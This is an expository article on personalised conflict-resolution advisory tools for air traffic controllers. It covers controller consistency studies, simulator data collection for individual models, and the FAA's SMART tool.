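# Personalised advisory systems for air traffic controllers, and how models of individual controllers are built from simulator data

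## Conflicts, advisories and the case for personal advice

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart and keep traffic moving. An advisory system is software that proposes instructions to a controller, who may accept, change or reject them. Designers have usually built these systems for controllers as a group, so everyone gets the same proposals. A personalised system uses simulator recordings of how one controller has handled traffic to propose instructions in that controller's style. The idea arose because controllers had rejected several earlier tools, or used them for purposes their designers had not intended, and some researchers suspected that the tools solved problems in ways controllers would not have chosen.

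### The en-route controller's task

An en-route controller handles aircraft that have left the busy airspace around one airport and not yet entered the airspace around the next. The controller watches a block of airspace, called a sector, on a radar display and instructs pilots, mostly by radio. According to the US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), the core of the job is to keep traffic flowing continuously while maintaining adequate separation between aircraft.

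En route, aircraft must usually be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Either is enough, so one aircraft may cross directly above another if 1,000 feet lie between them. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation, meaning that two aircraft are expected to be closer than both minimums at the same time.

For two aircraft at the same level, the test is their closest point of approach, the moment at which they are nearest each other on their present courses. Let r be the position of the second aircraft (the intruder) relative to the first, and let w be its relative velocity, which is the intruder's velocity minus the first aircraft's. After t minutes the intruder's relative position is r + wt, and the square of the distance between the two is |r|² + 2t(r·w) + t²|w|². That quantity is smallest where its rate of change, 2(r·w) + 2t|w|², equals zero, which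 gives

t = −r·w / |w|²

A negative t means the aircraft have already passed their closest point. Putting a positive t into r + wt gives the miss distance.

Suppose the first aircraft flies east and the intruder flies north, each at 8 miles a minute (480 knots). The intruder starts 40 miles east and 36 miles south of the first aircraft, so r = (40, −36). Its velocity is (0, 8) and the first aircraft's is (8, 0), so w = (−8, 8). This gives r·w = −320 − 288 = −608 and |w|² = 64 + 64 = 128, so t = 608/128 = 4.75 minutes. At that moment the intruder's relative position is (40 − 38, −36 + 38) = (2, 2), a distance of √8, or about 2.8 miles. The aircraft are in conflict, although they are now almost 54 miles apart. Without an instruction, they would be less than 5 miles apart for about 44 seconds.

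The arithmetic covers only one pair of aircraft and assumes that neither turns, climbs or changes speed, while a busy sector contains many pairs. The National Research Council noted that unaided controllers have difficulty predicting how several trajectories of varying speed will develop five minutes ahead, roughly the span of this example.

### Several safe answers to one conflict

A resolution is the instruction, or set of instructions, that removes a conflict. The controller can change an aircraft's heading, its level or its speed, or clear it direct to a point further along its route, which alters its track by cutting a corner. If each instruction takes effect at once, some of the possibilities for the two aircraft above are these:

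| Instruction | Distance at the closest point of approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 miles | Conflict; the northbound aircraft crosses first |
| Eastbound aircraft turns 10° right | 7.5 miles | It passes behind the northbound aircraft |
| Eastbound aircraft turns 20° left | 6.5 miles | It crosses in front of the northbound aircraft |
| Northbound aircraft turns 10° right | 7.5 miles | It still crosses first, with more room |
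| Eastbound aircraft slows to 432 knots | 5.6 miles | It passes behind the northbound aircraft |
| Either aircraft climbs or descends 1,000 feet in time | 2.8 miles sideways, 1,000 feet vertically | They cross at different levels |

If a later point on the eastbound aircraft's route lies 10 degrees to the right of its present track, a direct routing to that point also gives the 7.5 miles and shortens the flight. Some manoeuvres make the conflict worse. A left turn of only 10 degrees by the eastbound aircraft would cut the miss distance to 1.9 miles, because the two aircraft would then reach the crossing closer to the same time.

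The separation rule does not rank the safe options. A program that minimises extra distance might propose turning the eastbound aircraft 5 degrees right, which leaves 5.2 miles of separation. A controller who wants to allow for a slow response from the pilot might turn the same aircraft 10 degrees, and a colleague might change one aircraft's level so that the pair no longer needs watching. The program may therefore propose a different solution from the one the controller wanted, even though both are correct.

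### Detecting a conflict and advising on it

The National Research Council distinguished three kinds of software that can help with this work. A conflict probe projects an aircraft's trajectory and checks it for a future loss of separation. An interactive planning tool lets the controller try out changes before issuing them. A conflict resolution advisor proposes changes to the controller, and each proposal is called an advisory.

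A prediction that two aircraft will pass within 2.8 miles is either accurate or not, so a controller who disagrees with an accurate prediction has misjudged the traffic. But a controller who agrees that there is a conflict may still want a different resolution from the one an advisory proposes.

Advice also varies in how much it specifies. COMPAS, a German planning system used at Frankfurt from 1991, showed approach controllers one of four letters beside each aircraft, meaning expedite it, leave it alone, delay it by up to four minutes, or hold it for longer. The controller decided how to achieve any delay. The Descent Advisor, part of a US set of tools called the Center TRACON Automation System (CTAS), named the action, such as a descent to a particular level. It looked for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and suggested changes of speed and altitude first, with lateral manoeuvres only if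 neither was feasible. This order of preference is itself a style of solving conflicts, and a controller who usually turns aircraft would notice the difference.

### Tools that controllers left unused

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, examines whether controllers more readily accept advice that matches their own style. It starts with the history of rejected tools. Many tools for detecting and resolving conflicts came from projects that had explored full automation, such as AERA, ARC 2000 and PHARE. When the developers concluded that full automation was not feasible and that a human had to stay in control, they turned parts of these projects into decision aids. It is doubtful that controllers adopted those aids widely.

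The User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), a conflict detection aid, has a clearer record. Westin cites a study by Bolic, who found that controllers rejected URET in conflict situations because it did not reflect the way they managed conflicts. They also thought it too slow, since they had often spotted the conflict before it warned them. They used it instead to replace paper flight strips and to amend routes, uses its designers had not intended. Because URET's main task was detection, its history is better evidence about timing and working methods than about the choice between resolutions.

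The Controller Resolution Assistant (CORA) is a closer test of advice on resolutions. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, developed it for en-route controllers. Its designers built a library of controllers' strategies, and the program offered a ranked list of about four resolutions chosen to match what a large majority of controllers would do. Experienced controllers in small trials received it favourably overall, but they doubted at times whether a proposed resolution would remove the conflict, and they spent a good deal of time searching the list for one they liked. Preferences also differed between centres, with controllers in Lisbon favouring turns and those in Malmö favouring changes of level. A list that covers most controllers' habits therefore takes time to read while the aircraft close on each other.

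Some researchers attribute these disappointments to the algorithms, whose uncertain predictions led to missed conflicts and unreliable advice. Others blame alert thresholds that gave too many false warnings. Researchers also cite trust, workload and the perceived risk of relying on a machine as influences on whether people use automation. Westin adds that conflict-solving programs and controllers make decisions differently. The programs typically compute a single optimal answer, whereas controllers tend to use rules of thumb and settle for a resolution that is good enough. An optimal answer can also be hard to check, because the controller sees the proposed heading but not the reasoning behind it.

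The mismatch explanation is plausible, but the older evidence does not separate it from other causes. Controllers might also reject a tool that warned too late or proposed unreliable turns, even if it shared their style. Some tools gained acceptance without personal tailoring. The National Research Council expected that controllers might at first mistrust CTAS if its advice differed substantially from usual practice. Yet their confidence rose after they used its final-approach tool with live traffic and saw traffic flow improve by 13 percent. Developers had spent years working with local controllers to adapt the system to each site, and trainees could compare its advice with their own instructions before relying on it. Introducing a tool patiently is therefore an alternative to personalising it, at least for spacing arrivals.

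### Strategic conformance, and three kinds of model

Strategic conformance is the degree to which a tool's solutions and apparent reasoning match those of the human who uses it. The solution is the action, such as turning aircraft A behind aircraft B, and the reasoning is the reason for it, perhaps that A is slower. Westin calls the reasoning "apparent" because a controller can only infer it from what the tool proposes. Two programs that work in entirely different ways could therefore have the same strategic conformance if their output gave the controller the same impression.

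How closely an advisory matches its user depends partly on where the model behind it came from:

- An optimised model pursues stated objectives, such as a short path, and uses no controller's resolutions. In the example above it might choose the 5-degree turn.
- A group model pools the resolutions of several controllers. CORA comes close to this, since its library held strategies that most controllers would recognise.
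- A personal model uses one controller's recorded resolutions. If that controller habitually turns the eastbound aircraft well behind the other, the model should propose the same.

The argument for personal models is that controllers differ, so a group model will suit some of them badly. An advisory that resembles what the controller was about to do should also be quick to understand and check, which matters when only minutes remain. Kirwan and Flynn, who worked on the ideas behind CORA, made the same case for modelling controllers in general: the advice would look reasonable, it would rest on time-tested methods, and controllers would more easily see when something had gone wrong. Some support comes from driving, where Goodrich and Boer tuned a car's cruise control to the way skilled drivers brake and keep their distance, and found improvements in trust, overall safety and how well drivers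 detected the system's limits.

Kirwan and Flynn also set out objections. If the software only reproduces what controllers do, it may add nothing, and it will repeat their mistakes. Controllers' strategies are also hard to extract, because experts cannot readily explain their expertise. The remaining objection is that no single strategy fits everyone if controllers differ. This applies to group models, and a personal model is meant to address it. Repeated mistakes are a greater concern when a model is built from one controller's data, because there is no data from colleagues to offset that controller's errors. Controllers may also check an advisory less than its reliability warrants if it looks familiar.

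Westin tested the idea without building a model. He recorded controllers' resolutions and replayed them to the same controllers, disguised as a program's output. The controllers accepted their own resolutions more often than a colleague's, which were different but also safe. A working personal model would have to produce such resolutions for traffic its user has never seen, and Westin said the most important technical obstacle was extracting an individual's preferences and problem-solving style. He expected the greatest benefit when a new tool is first introduced, before its users have had the experience that builds trust.

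### What is in use in 2026

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited use of a new advisory tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. According to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026), SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, so that staff can consider changes to schedules and routes hours or days in advance. On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 US en-route centres.

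SMART makes recommendations but no decisions. According to Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*, FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities that run the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. Other accounts describe a more direct role for controllers. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, says local controllers make the decision, and Airways' *FAA Prepares to Field SMART in Washington in First Operational Deployment* cites a POLITICO report from before the launch that SMART would advise controllers handling flights at the Washington airports. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, agrees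 with Pope that local management decides, and adds that controllers remain responsible for separation. The controllers' union president, Nick Daniels, said in April that "Humans will separate airplanes," as quoted in AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*.

The FAA reports that by the time of the extension, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. These figures measure efficiency, but more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the agency in October to suspend the rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. The November announcement did not answer those questions.

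The FAA's pre-launch fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* also uses the word "conflict", but more broadly, for clashes between the plans of airlines, operators and the FAA. These may be discovered only when flights are at the gate, taxiing or already in the air. SMART is a planning layer that looks for them before departure and updates its forecasts through the day. A controller with two aircraft less than five minutes from their closest point of approach needs a different kind of tool.

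The FAA also does not describe any way for SMART to adapt to individual controllers, such as learning that one prefers to turn an aircraft behind another while a colleague would change its level. The agency's fact sheet lists airline schedules, weather, airport capacity, airspace conditions and operational constraints as inputs, and the purpose is a single shared picture that the agency and the airlines can agree on. Controller staffing is among the data streams, but as a measure of how much traffic a facility can handle.

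## How controllers differ, and how often each repeats the same solution

A personal model can improve on a group model only if controllers differ from one another and each is fairly consistent, meaning they usually solve the same or a similar conflict in the same way. If a controller's choices followed no pattern, a model could learn nothing from recordings of them.

### One conflict, solved four times

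Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) tested both conditions in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. In the earlier replay experiment, controllers had rejected about a quarter of their own disguised resolutions, possibly because they did not always solve the conflict in the same way. The new study involved 14 people in Sweden: five experienced controllers and nine trainees about to begin on-the-job training.

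The test conflict took place in a simulated en-route sector 80 nautical miles square. One aircraft flew west and the other north, at the same level and speed, and they would have met in the middle of the sector without an instruction. The researchers chose this symmetrical arrangement so that both aircraft had the same options and no resolution was obviously best. Participants could change headings and speeds but not levels. When they selected an aircraft, the screen displayed a solution space diagram, which shows the headings and speeds open to that aircraft and marks those that lead to a conflict.

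Each participant completed 14 training runs and then ten two-minute scenarios. Four contained the same test conflict. The other six were dummies, which made it harder to recognise the conflict and repeat a remembered answer. For the same reason, the researchers rotated the traffic picture by 180 degrees in two of the four repeats. They counted a participant as consistent if at least three of the four resolutions matched.

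### Four ways to describe a resolution

Two resolutions can match in one respect and differ in another, so the researchers compared them in four ways:

- the instruction itself, meaning which aircraft the participant moved first and which way it turned
- the number of aircraft the participant moved
- the resulting traffic pattern, meaning which aircraft passed behind the other
- whether the controlled aircraft, which is the one the participant moved first, went behind or in front of the other.

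A companion paper on the same data, *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015), lists which controllers were consistent on each description. The table gives the counts.

| Description | Consistent participants (of 14) | Their choices |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft moved first | 6 | Four chose one aircraft, two the other |
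| Direction of the first turn | 8 | Seven right, one left |
| Aircraft and turn together | 3 | All right turns, one with one aircraft and two with the other |
| Number of aircraft moved | 8 | Four moved one, four moved both |
| Who passes behind whom | 8 | Seven one way, one the other |
| Controlled aircraft behind or in front | 11 | Seven behind, four in front |

Some participants moved both aircraft on purpose. One gave the reason as "Divide the delay across the two aircraft." In other runs, the second instruction was probably a correction after the first had not worked, so the number of aircraft moved does not always reflect a participant's style.

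The counts for turn direction and for which aircraft passes behind are equal because the same eight people are in both. In this conflict both counts measure the same habit, since the turn direction determines which aircraft crosses first. If the westbound aircraft turns right, it heads north and crosses ahead of the northbound one. If the northbound aircraft turns right, it heads east and passes behind the westbound one. The westbound aircraft crosses first in both cases, and a left turn by either aircraft reverses the order.

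Three of the participants show how much the verdict depends on the description:

| Description | Participant 2 | Participant 7 | Participant 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft moved first | Each aircraft twice | Westbound all four times | Each aircraft twice |
| Direction of the first turn | Right all four times | Right all four times | Twice right, twice left |
| Who passes first | Westbound all four times | Westbound all four times | Each aircraft twice |
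| Controlled aircraft | Twice behind, twice in front | In front all four times | Behind all four times |

Participant 11 consistently sent the controlled aircraft behind the other, but did not favour controlling either one. This participant would have seemed inconsistent from the turns alone. Participant 2 always turned the chosen aircraft right, which put it behind in two runs and in front in the other two. A model trained on the wrong description of these solutions could miss either habit.

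### How strong the evidence for consistency is

All 14 participants were consistent on at least one description, and ten of them gave the same answer all four times on at least one. This is weaker evidence than it appears. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold for consistency is hard to set when a description has only two options. Someone choosing by coin toss would give the same answer in at least three of four runs 62.5 percent of the time, so about nine of 14 people choosing this way would count as consistent. The counts for aircraft choice, turn direction and the number of aircraft moved are no higher than that.

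The evidence for consistency is stronger for the choice between passing behind and passing in front. Six participants made the same choice all four times, whereas about two would be expected to if each choice were a coin toss. A result of six or more would occur by chance in roughly one study in 200. However, the researchers examined several descriptions, which made it more likely that one would produce a striking result by chance. Participants who were more consistent on this description also tended to rate themselves as more consistent (a correlation of 0.49).

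All five experienced controllers were consistent on this description, with four sending aircraft behind and one in front. Six of the nine trainees were consistent, three sending aircraft behind and three in front. But only two of the five experienced controllers were consistent in the number of aircraft they moved, compared with six of the nine trainees, so experience did not make controllers more consistent in general.

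Participants also differed in when they acted. Their first instructions came between 23 and 80 seconds into the scenario, and only eight of the 14 acted within the same 15-second window in all four runs. An advisory timed to suit one controller might reach another who has already solved the conflict.

The participants' stated preferences did not match their choices in the simulator. Turning the northbound aircraft right, behind the westbound one, accounted for 34 percent of all resolutions in the simulator. When the participants later saw a screenshot of the conflict, four said they would send the westbound aircraft behind the northbound one, and nobody proposed the reverse.

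### More conflicts, more detail

The symmetrical conflict is a single case, and most of the participants had trained for or worked in approach control. Westin also analysed the resolutions of 16 controllers at Shannon in Ireland, nearly all of whom worked en-route positions or were training for them. They solved four different conflicts four times each. These conflicts were asymmetrical and their geometry favoured one solution, so Westin expected the controllers to be more consistent and to agree more.

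That did not happen in every conflict. In one, all 16 controllers consistently sent the same aircraft ahead, and 13 of them usually did so by instructing that aircraft. In another, only seven were consistent about which aircraft went first. In a third, seven controllers consistently took the controlled aircraft in front and five consistently took it behind, which is the kind of split that would justify a personal model.

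Consistency also fell as the descriptions became more detailed. In the conflict with the least agreement on order, ten controllers were consistent in whether they moved one aircraft or both. Only one was consistent when the choice of aircraft, the type of instruction and its direction also had to match. The 63 usable recordings of that conflict contained 32 different resolutions.

The solution space diagram may have increased the variety of solutions in Westin's results, because it displays options that a controller might not otherwise think of. The simulator also excluded level changes, which en-route controllers use often, so the recordings do not show how consistently controllers choose between a turn and a climb.

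### Differences in judging risk

Controllers also differ in how dangerous they judge a situation to be, before they choose a resolution. *Individual Differences in the Effect of Vertical Separation on Conflict Detection* examined how 14 controllers rated the risk for pairs of aircraft. When the two aircraft were at the same level, the ratings showed no individual differences. As the vertical separation grew to 2,000 and then 4,000 feet, some controllers lowered their ratings progressively more than others.

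*Conflict Detection in Air Traffic Control* (Stankovic, Rantanen and Ponomarenko, 2011) gives more detail on this experiment. The controllers gave ratings on a 12-point scale and fell into two groups of seven. The group that responded more to vertical separation also gave lower ratings overall, and its members were older and more experienced. Experience may therefore explain some of what looks like personal style.

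The same controllers also rated how likely they would be to intervene. These ratings averaged 9.27, compared with 7.30 for risk, and only four of the 14 controllers considered vertical separation when making them. Many controllers intervene as a precaution, so those who disagree about risk may still act alike. The simulator recordings used to build personal models capture these interventions but not the judgments behind them.

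A larger study, *Determinants of Conflict Detection*, supports the finding that controllers weigh the same information differently. It used three horizontal distances, including the distance between the aircraft at their closest point of approach, to predict risk judgments. The model accounted for 44 to 50 percent of the variation in judgments by 161 certified controllers, but the importance of each distance varied considerably from person to person. This is good evidence that controllers differ, but not that each one would give the same rating to the same traffic a week later.

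### Where styles come from

Training is one likely source of the differences between controllers. Westin and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration report by Mogford, Murphy and colleagues (1994), *Application of research techniques for documenting cognitive processes in air traffic control*, for the suggestion that a controller's style can be traced to training and to the instructor's style. In *Determining Air Traffic Controller Proficiency*, de Jong and Borst (2022) write that the instructors who assess trainees are biased by their own ways of working. This bias could carry an instructor's style over to trainees, because those who want to pass have a reason to work the same way. Neither point shows how much of a style remains after years of independent work.

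Meyer, Boonsong and colleagues studied 13 en-route controllers at Malmö for *Mapping the Decision-Making Process of Conflict Detection and Resolution in En-Route Control*. The controllers had almost 17 years of experience on average. Each solved a right-angle conflict, then explained their decisions while watching a replay that showed where they had looked. They differed widely in the information they used, their timing and the resolution they preferred. The researchers suggest that controllers develop decision-making skill individually because no standard beyond the operating procedures specifies it in detail.

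The trainees in the 2015 study may have been following a rule they were taught. Under the international rules of the air, an aircraft gives way to one on its right, so in the test conflict the northbound aircraft would give way to the westbound one. All five trainees who were consistent about the order of crossing let the westbound aircraft go first. The three experienced controllers who were consistent split two to one. With so few people, this is at most a hint that controllers follow rules learned in training less strictly as they gain experience.

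Some preferences that a program might learn from one controller are common to the whole profession. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers expect standard traffic flows, tidy headings and manoeuvres that look natural, and designers find these preferences hard to write into an optimised model. A group model could learn them from pooled recordings. They also help when one controller hands traffic over to another, so a personal model should not treat them as one controller's habits.

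### The limit that inconsistency sets

Inconsistency limits how often any model can be right if it has no way to tell one case from the next. Suppose a controller passes behind in 75 percent of cases and turns right in 80 percent, and the two choices are independent. The possible combinations then occur this often:

| | Turns right | Turns left |
|---|---|---|
| Passes behind | 60% | 15% |
| Passes in front | 20% | 5% |

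The best fixed prediction is "behind, turning right", which gets both choices correct 60 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.80). More recordings would make the estimates of these percentages more precise but would not raise the 60 percent limit. A third independent choice that the controller makes the same way in 90 percent of cases would lower the limit to 54 percent. An advisory has to specify an aircraft and a heading, and these are the details on which controllers are least consistent.

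The calculation changes if the choices are linked. With the same 75 and 80 percent, the best fixed prediction could be right anywhere from 55 to 75 percent of the time. In the symmetrical conflict, the aircraft and the habit together determine the turn, because "westbound, behind" can only mean a left turn. A model could therefore predict the habit and work out the turn from the geometry.

The 2015 counts give a rough idea of how much a personal model could improve on a group model. Participants sent the controlled aircraft behind in 33 of the 56 runs, so a group model that always predicted "behind" would have been right 59 percent of the time. Predicting each run from what the same participant did most often in the other three would have been right in 39 runs, or 70 percent. The improvement is worthwhile, but it applies to only one two-way choice in one conflict.

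### Variation as skill

Critics of this limit can argue that much of the variation is skilled adaptation to circumstances missing from the model's data. For example, a controller might always send one aircraft behind the other when traffic is light and in front when it is heavy, and have light traffic three-quarters of the time. A model without traffic data would be right in 75 percent of cases, while one with it could be right every time. The controller's apparent inconsistency would come entirely from the missing traffic data.

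Some of the controllers interviewed by Meyer and colleagues named one preferred resolution for complex traffic and another for simple traffic. When there was little else to do, some would also wait to see whether the wind widened a gap of less than 5 miles, because they had time to intervene if it did not. Stankovic and colleagues cite Leroux's description of three policies for different workloads: "be elegant first", "be efficient first" and "be safe and nothing more". Controllers also learn new methods from difficult situations and from colleagues, so last year's recordings may show habits they have since improved.

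Adaptation to traffic is a weaker explanation for the 2015 results, because the conflict and the surrounding aircraft started out the same each time. Timing did not explain the differences either, since Westin found no significant link between when participants gave their first instruction and what they did. The rotation of the picture might explain some of the differences. A participant who always moved whichever aircraft was lower on the screen would appear to alternate between the two aircraft.

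One way to separate skill from noise is to compare how much a controller's decisions vary across different situations with how much they vary when the same situation is repeated. Skilful adaptation should increase the first kind of variation but not the second. Westin describes a simulation in which Thomas and colleagues applied an index of this kind to 12 controllers. Those with more and longer losses of separation tended to be less consistent, which suggests that not all variation is skill.

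Some controllers may not care which aircraft they move. Westin and colleagues could not tell whether participants chose the aircraft carefully or picked one more or less arbitrarily to get the traffic pattern they wanted. If the choice was arbitrary, more data would not make it predictable. But a wrong prediction would also matter less, because the controller might be just as willing to accept a turn for the other aircraft.

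## Recording a controller's resolutions in a simulator

To build a personal model, researchers need many examples that pair a traffic situation with one controller's response. Live traffic seldom produces the same situation twice, so researchers usually collect these examples in a simulator, where they can choose the conflicts and repeat them. The choice of simulator affects which habits can appear in the data, because controllers can act only in ways the program allows.

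### The interactive conflict solver

An interactive conflict solver shows a controller conflicts one at a time and records how the controller resolves each one. Tran, Pham and colleagues built one as a web application at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and describe it in *An Interactive Conflict Solver for Learning Air Traffic Conflict Resolutions* (2020). They wanted controllers to take a direct part in developing the tool that would later advise them.

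The program first generates a scenario in which five aircraft cruise at the same speed through a circular area without airways. The ownship, the only aircraft the controller can turn, is in conflict with one other aircraft, the intruder. It has no conflict with the other three at the start, but a careless turn can create one. The program picks a random time to the closest point of approach, between 4 and 8 minutes, and a random angle between the two conflicting tracks, from 0 degrees (one aircraft behind the other) to 180 degrees (head-on).

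Because the aircraft all fly at the same speed, the conflicts are less varied than this range of angles suggests. If two aircraft fly at speed v and their tracks differ by an angle φ, they approach each other at 2v sin(φ/2). At 480 knots, that is 16 miles a minute head-on but only 0.7 miles a minute at 5 degrees. Two aircraft due to meet in 4 minutes at 5 degrees would start 2.8 miles apart, which is already too close. At 0 degrees the distance between them never changes, so the data cannot include a fast aircraft catching up with a slow one on the same track.

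The display has a lateral view on the left and a vertical view on the right, although the experiment used only lateral resolutions. The ownship's path is blue and the intruder's is red. A red circle marks the predicted loss of separation, so the controller does not have to find the conflict. The controller clicks on the ownship's path to add a turning point, then drags the point to a new position. The ownship will fly straight to the turning point, and from there straight to its original exit from the area.

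As the controller drags the turning point, the program recalculates the ownship's separation from the other aircraft. The red circle remains while the intruder is too close and disappears when the path is clear. If the new path would conflict with one of the other three aircraft, a red circle marks that conflict instead. The program saves the turning point's final position with the scenario.

The crossing conflict from the first section, between an eastbound and a northbound aircraft at 480 knots, would fit the solver's limits. The tracks cross at 90 degrees, and the closest point of approach is 4.75 minutes away. Suppose the eastbound aircraft is the ownship and leaves the area 80 miles ahead. Two of the many possible turning points are:

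| Turning point | First turn | Time until the turn back | Distance at the closest point of approach | Extra distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 miles ahead, 7 miles to the right | 10° | 5.1 minutes | 7.5 miles | 1.2 miles |
| 20 miles ahead, 7 miles to the right | 19° | 2.6 minutes | 7.5 miles | 1.6 miles |

Both paths pass behind the other aircraft by the same margin. A controller who prefers gentle turns might choose the point 40 miles ahead, while one who wants the aircraft heading back to its exit sooner might choose the nearer point. The saved position records this difference in style.

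The solver does not let the controller choose which aircraft to turn, turn both, or wait before turning. Controllers often make these choices differently when a scenario is repeated, so removing them makes the data easier to model. But a personal model trained on the data would have no evidence of whether its user would have preferred to turn the intruder.

### What the live warning does to the data

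At an ordinary radar display, a controller has to judge whether a turn will be large enough before giving the instruction. With the solver, the controller can move the point until the red circle disappears and then adjust it further. The saved point is a choice among options the program has checked, so it does not show how well the controller would have judged the turn unaided.

This can be an advantage for a personal model, because the controller's misjudgments are less likely to enter the data. An advisory tool could also run the same check on its own proposals. The model then needs to learn which of several safe options its user prefers.

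However, the warning circle may influence the margin a controller chooses. It disappears as soon as the predicted distance reaches the minimum, and a controller in a hurry may stop dragging there. *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning* (Guleria, 2024) recorded eight controllers on a more realistic radar display, and their average separations ranged from 7.7 to 9.6 miles. If a controller's resolutions in the solver clustered just above 5 miles, the likely cause would be the warning rather than a preference for narrow margins. Recording the whole drag would help, because it would show which safe positions the controller tried and abandoned.

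The warning is also a weaker test of safety than the one instructors use. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), instructors assessed software agents on exercises from the basic course at NATS, the UK's en-route air traffic control provider. One agent never lost separation, but the assessor rated its safety unsatisfactory because it had not ensured separation in several situations. To ensure separation, a controller must give instructions that remain safe even if the weather changes or the pilot responds late. A path that narrowly clears the red circle could fail to meet that standard.

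### Recording in SectorX

SectorX is a research simulator with a radar display modelled on the one at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre. Controllers use menus to issue commands to moving traffic, in a simplified version of the real job. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues used SectorX to record 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden before a 2022 trial of personalised advice.

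Each controller solved each of six scenarios six times. A scenario contained up to 22 aircraft and one conflict, between two aircraft at the same level. The researchers set the predicted miss distance to zero so that the geometry would not favour one solution. As in the 2015 study, they rotated the scenarios to disguise the repeats. Controllers could change headings and levels, and had to get every aircraft to its planned exit point at the right level.

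Each scenario lasted 2.5 minutes and ran at double speed, so it covered five minutes of traffic. This gave the researchers more resolutions from each session, and 14 controllers and other experts at a workshop accepted the compromise. But double speed may change how controllers resolve conflicts. If a controller takes 20 seconds to decide, 40 seconds pass in the simulation, and an aircraft at 480 knots flies 5.3 nautical miles instead of 2.7. The controller may then need to turn the aircraft more than at normal speed, and the recorded timing would be a poor guide to when an advisory should appear.

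An earlier study, *Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks* (van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2020), used longer runs. It recorded 12 university staff and students in four 20-minute runs each. The sector resembled one near Amsterdam, and each run contained ten conflicts with crossing angles between 45 and 135 degrees. Participants could change an aircraft's heading or speed, or send it direct to a point. With every command, the program saved an image of the controlled aircraft's solution space diagram, which was later used as input to a convolutional neural network.

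This method captures choices that the solver excludes, such as which aircraft to instruct and when, but it saves nothing when a participant looks at a conflict and decides to wait. The picture also shows only the moment of the command. Some participants planned several steps ahead and deliberately turned an aircraft towards a distant conflict while they dealt with a nearer one. Such a turn looks like a mistake in the data unless the model also uses the later commands.

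### How much data each person supplied

The studies made different compromises between the number of conflicts and the number of repeats:

| Source | People recorded | Data from each person | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | 1 controller | 500 conflicts | Randomly generated conflicts, with no planned repeats |
| van Rooijen and colleagues | 12 university staff and students | 80 minutes, with 40 planned conflicts | Two traffic scenarios, each run twice |
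| Westin and colleagues | 34 controllers | 36 conflicts | Six scenarios, each run six times |
| Guleria | 8 controllers | 30 to 612 conflicts | Five crossing angles, with varied timing |

The solver can be used to collect many examples because the controller edits a planned path and does not have to watch the aircraft fly it. At 2.5 minutes each, 500 conflicts in SectorX would take almost 21 hours. But without repeated conflicts, researchers cannot measure the controller's consistency directly from the solver's data. Tran and colleagues assumed that their controller used the same strategy throughout, and proposed consistency as a subject for further study.

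The 2022 trial measured consistency only roughly. If a controller turns right in five of six repeats, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 36 to almost 100 percent. There were also too few recordings to train a reliable network for each controller, so the researchers built the personal models from patterns they found in the repeats. Pooling the recordings gave them enough data to train two group models, the first on 720 resolutions and the second on 1,296.

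Guleria collected larger datasets from some controllers and simplified the display less. The controllers used ESCAPE Light, a EUROCONTROL simulator with a realistic radar display, and handled traffic on the actual airways of a Singapore sector. The simulator logged each aircraft's position every five seconds. Guleria compared each changed path with the original to find which aircraft the controller had turned, when, in which direction and how far, and where it had rejoined its route. All eight controllers saw a common set of 30 conflicts, so Guleria could compare the controllers directly.

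Guleria criticises the solver's display as too abstract, and the recordings partly support this. At a crossing near the sector boundary, some controllers turned aircraft the other way to stay away from the boundary. The solver's circular area has no neighbouring sector to avoid. The two controllers who knew the Singapore airspace also made larger turns, averaging 36 and 32 degrees, while the other six had averages between 11 and 18 degrees. Some of what looks like personal style may therefore come from knowledge of local traffic, although two controllers are too few to distinguish style from local knowledge.

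In the realistic recordings, Guleria's controllers began their manoeuvres an average of 7.4 minutes before the loss of separation. Most of the solver's scenarios start closer to the loss of separation than that, so they may show how controllers handle conflicts they would normally have solved already.

### What the simulator leaves out

Neither the solver nor the SectorX studies required any radio communication. In live traffic, the controller speaks, the pilot reads the instruction back, and the aircraft turns some time later. In the crossing example, a 5-degree right turn by the eastbound aircraft leaves 5.2 miles of separation if it begins at once, but only 4.9 miles if it begins 30 seconds late. A 10-degree turn would still leave 7.0 miles. Controllers who work with aircraft that respond instantly may come to use smaller turns, and a model built from their data would reproduce those turns.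 Each radio instruction also takes up time on a shared frequency, so controllers may prefer one instruction to two.

Van Rooijen and colleagues left out wind to make participants easier to compare. Wind can change the miss distance when one aircraft is following its route and the other is on an assigned heading, because only the first corrects for wind. A 60-knot crosswind would push the second aircraft sideways by a nautical mile a minute. Recordings made without wind contain no examples of a controller allowing for this drift.

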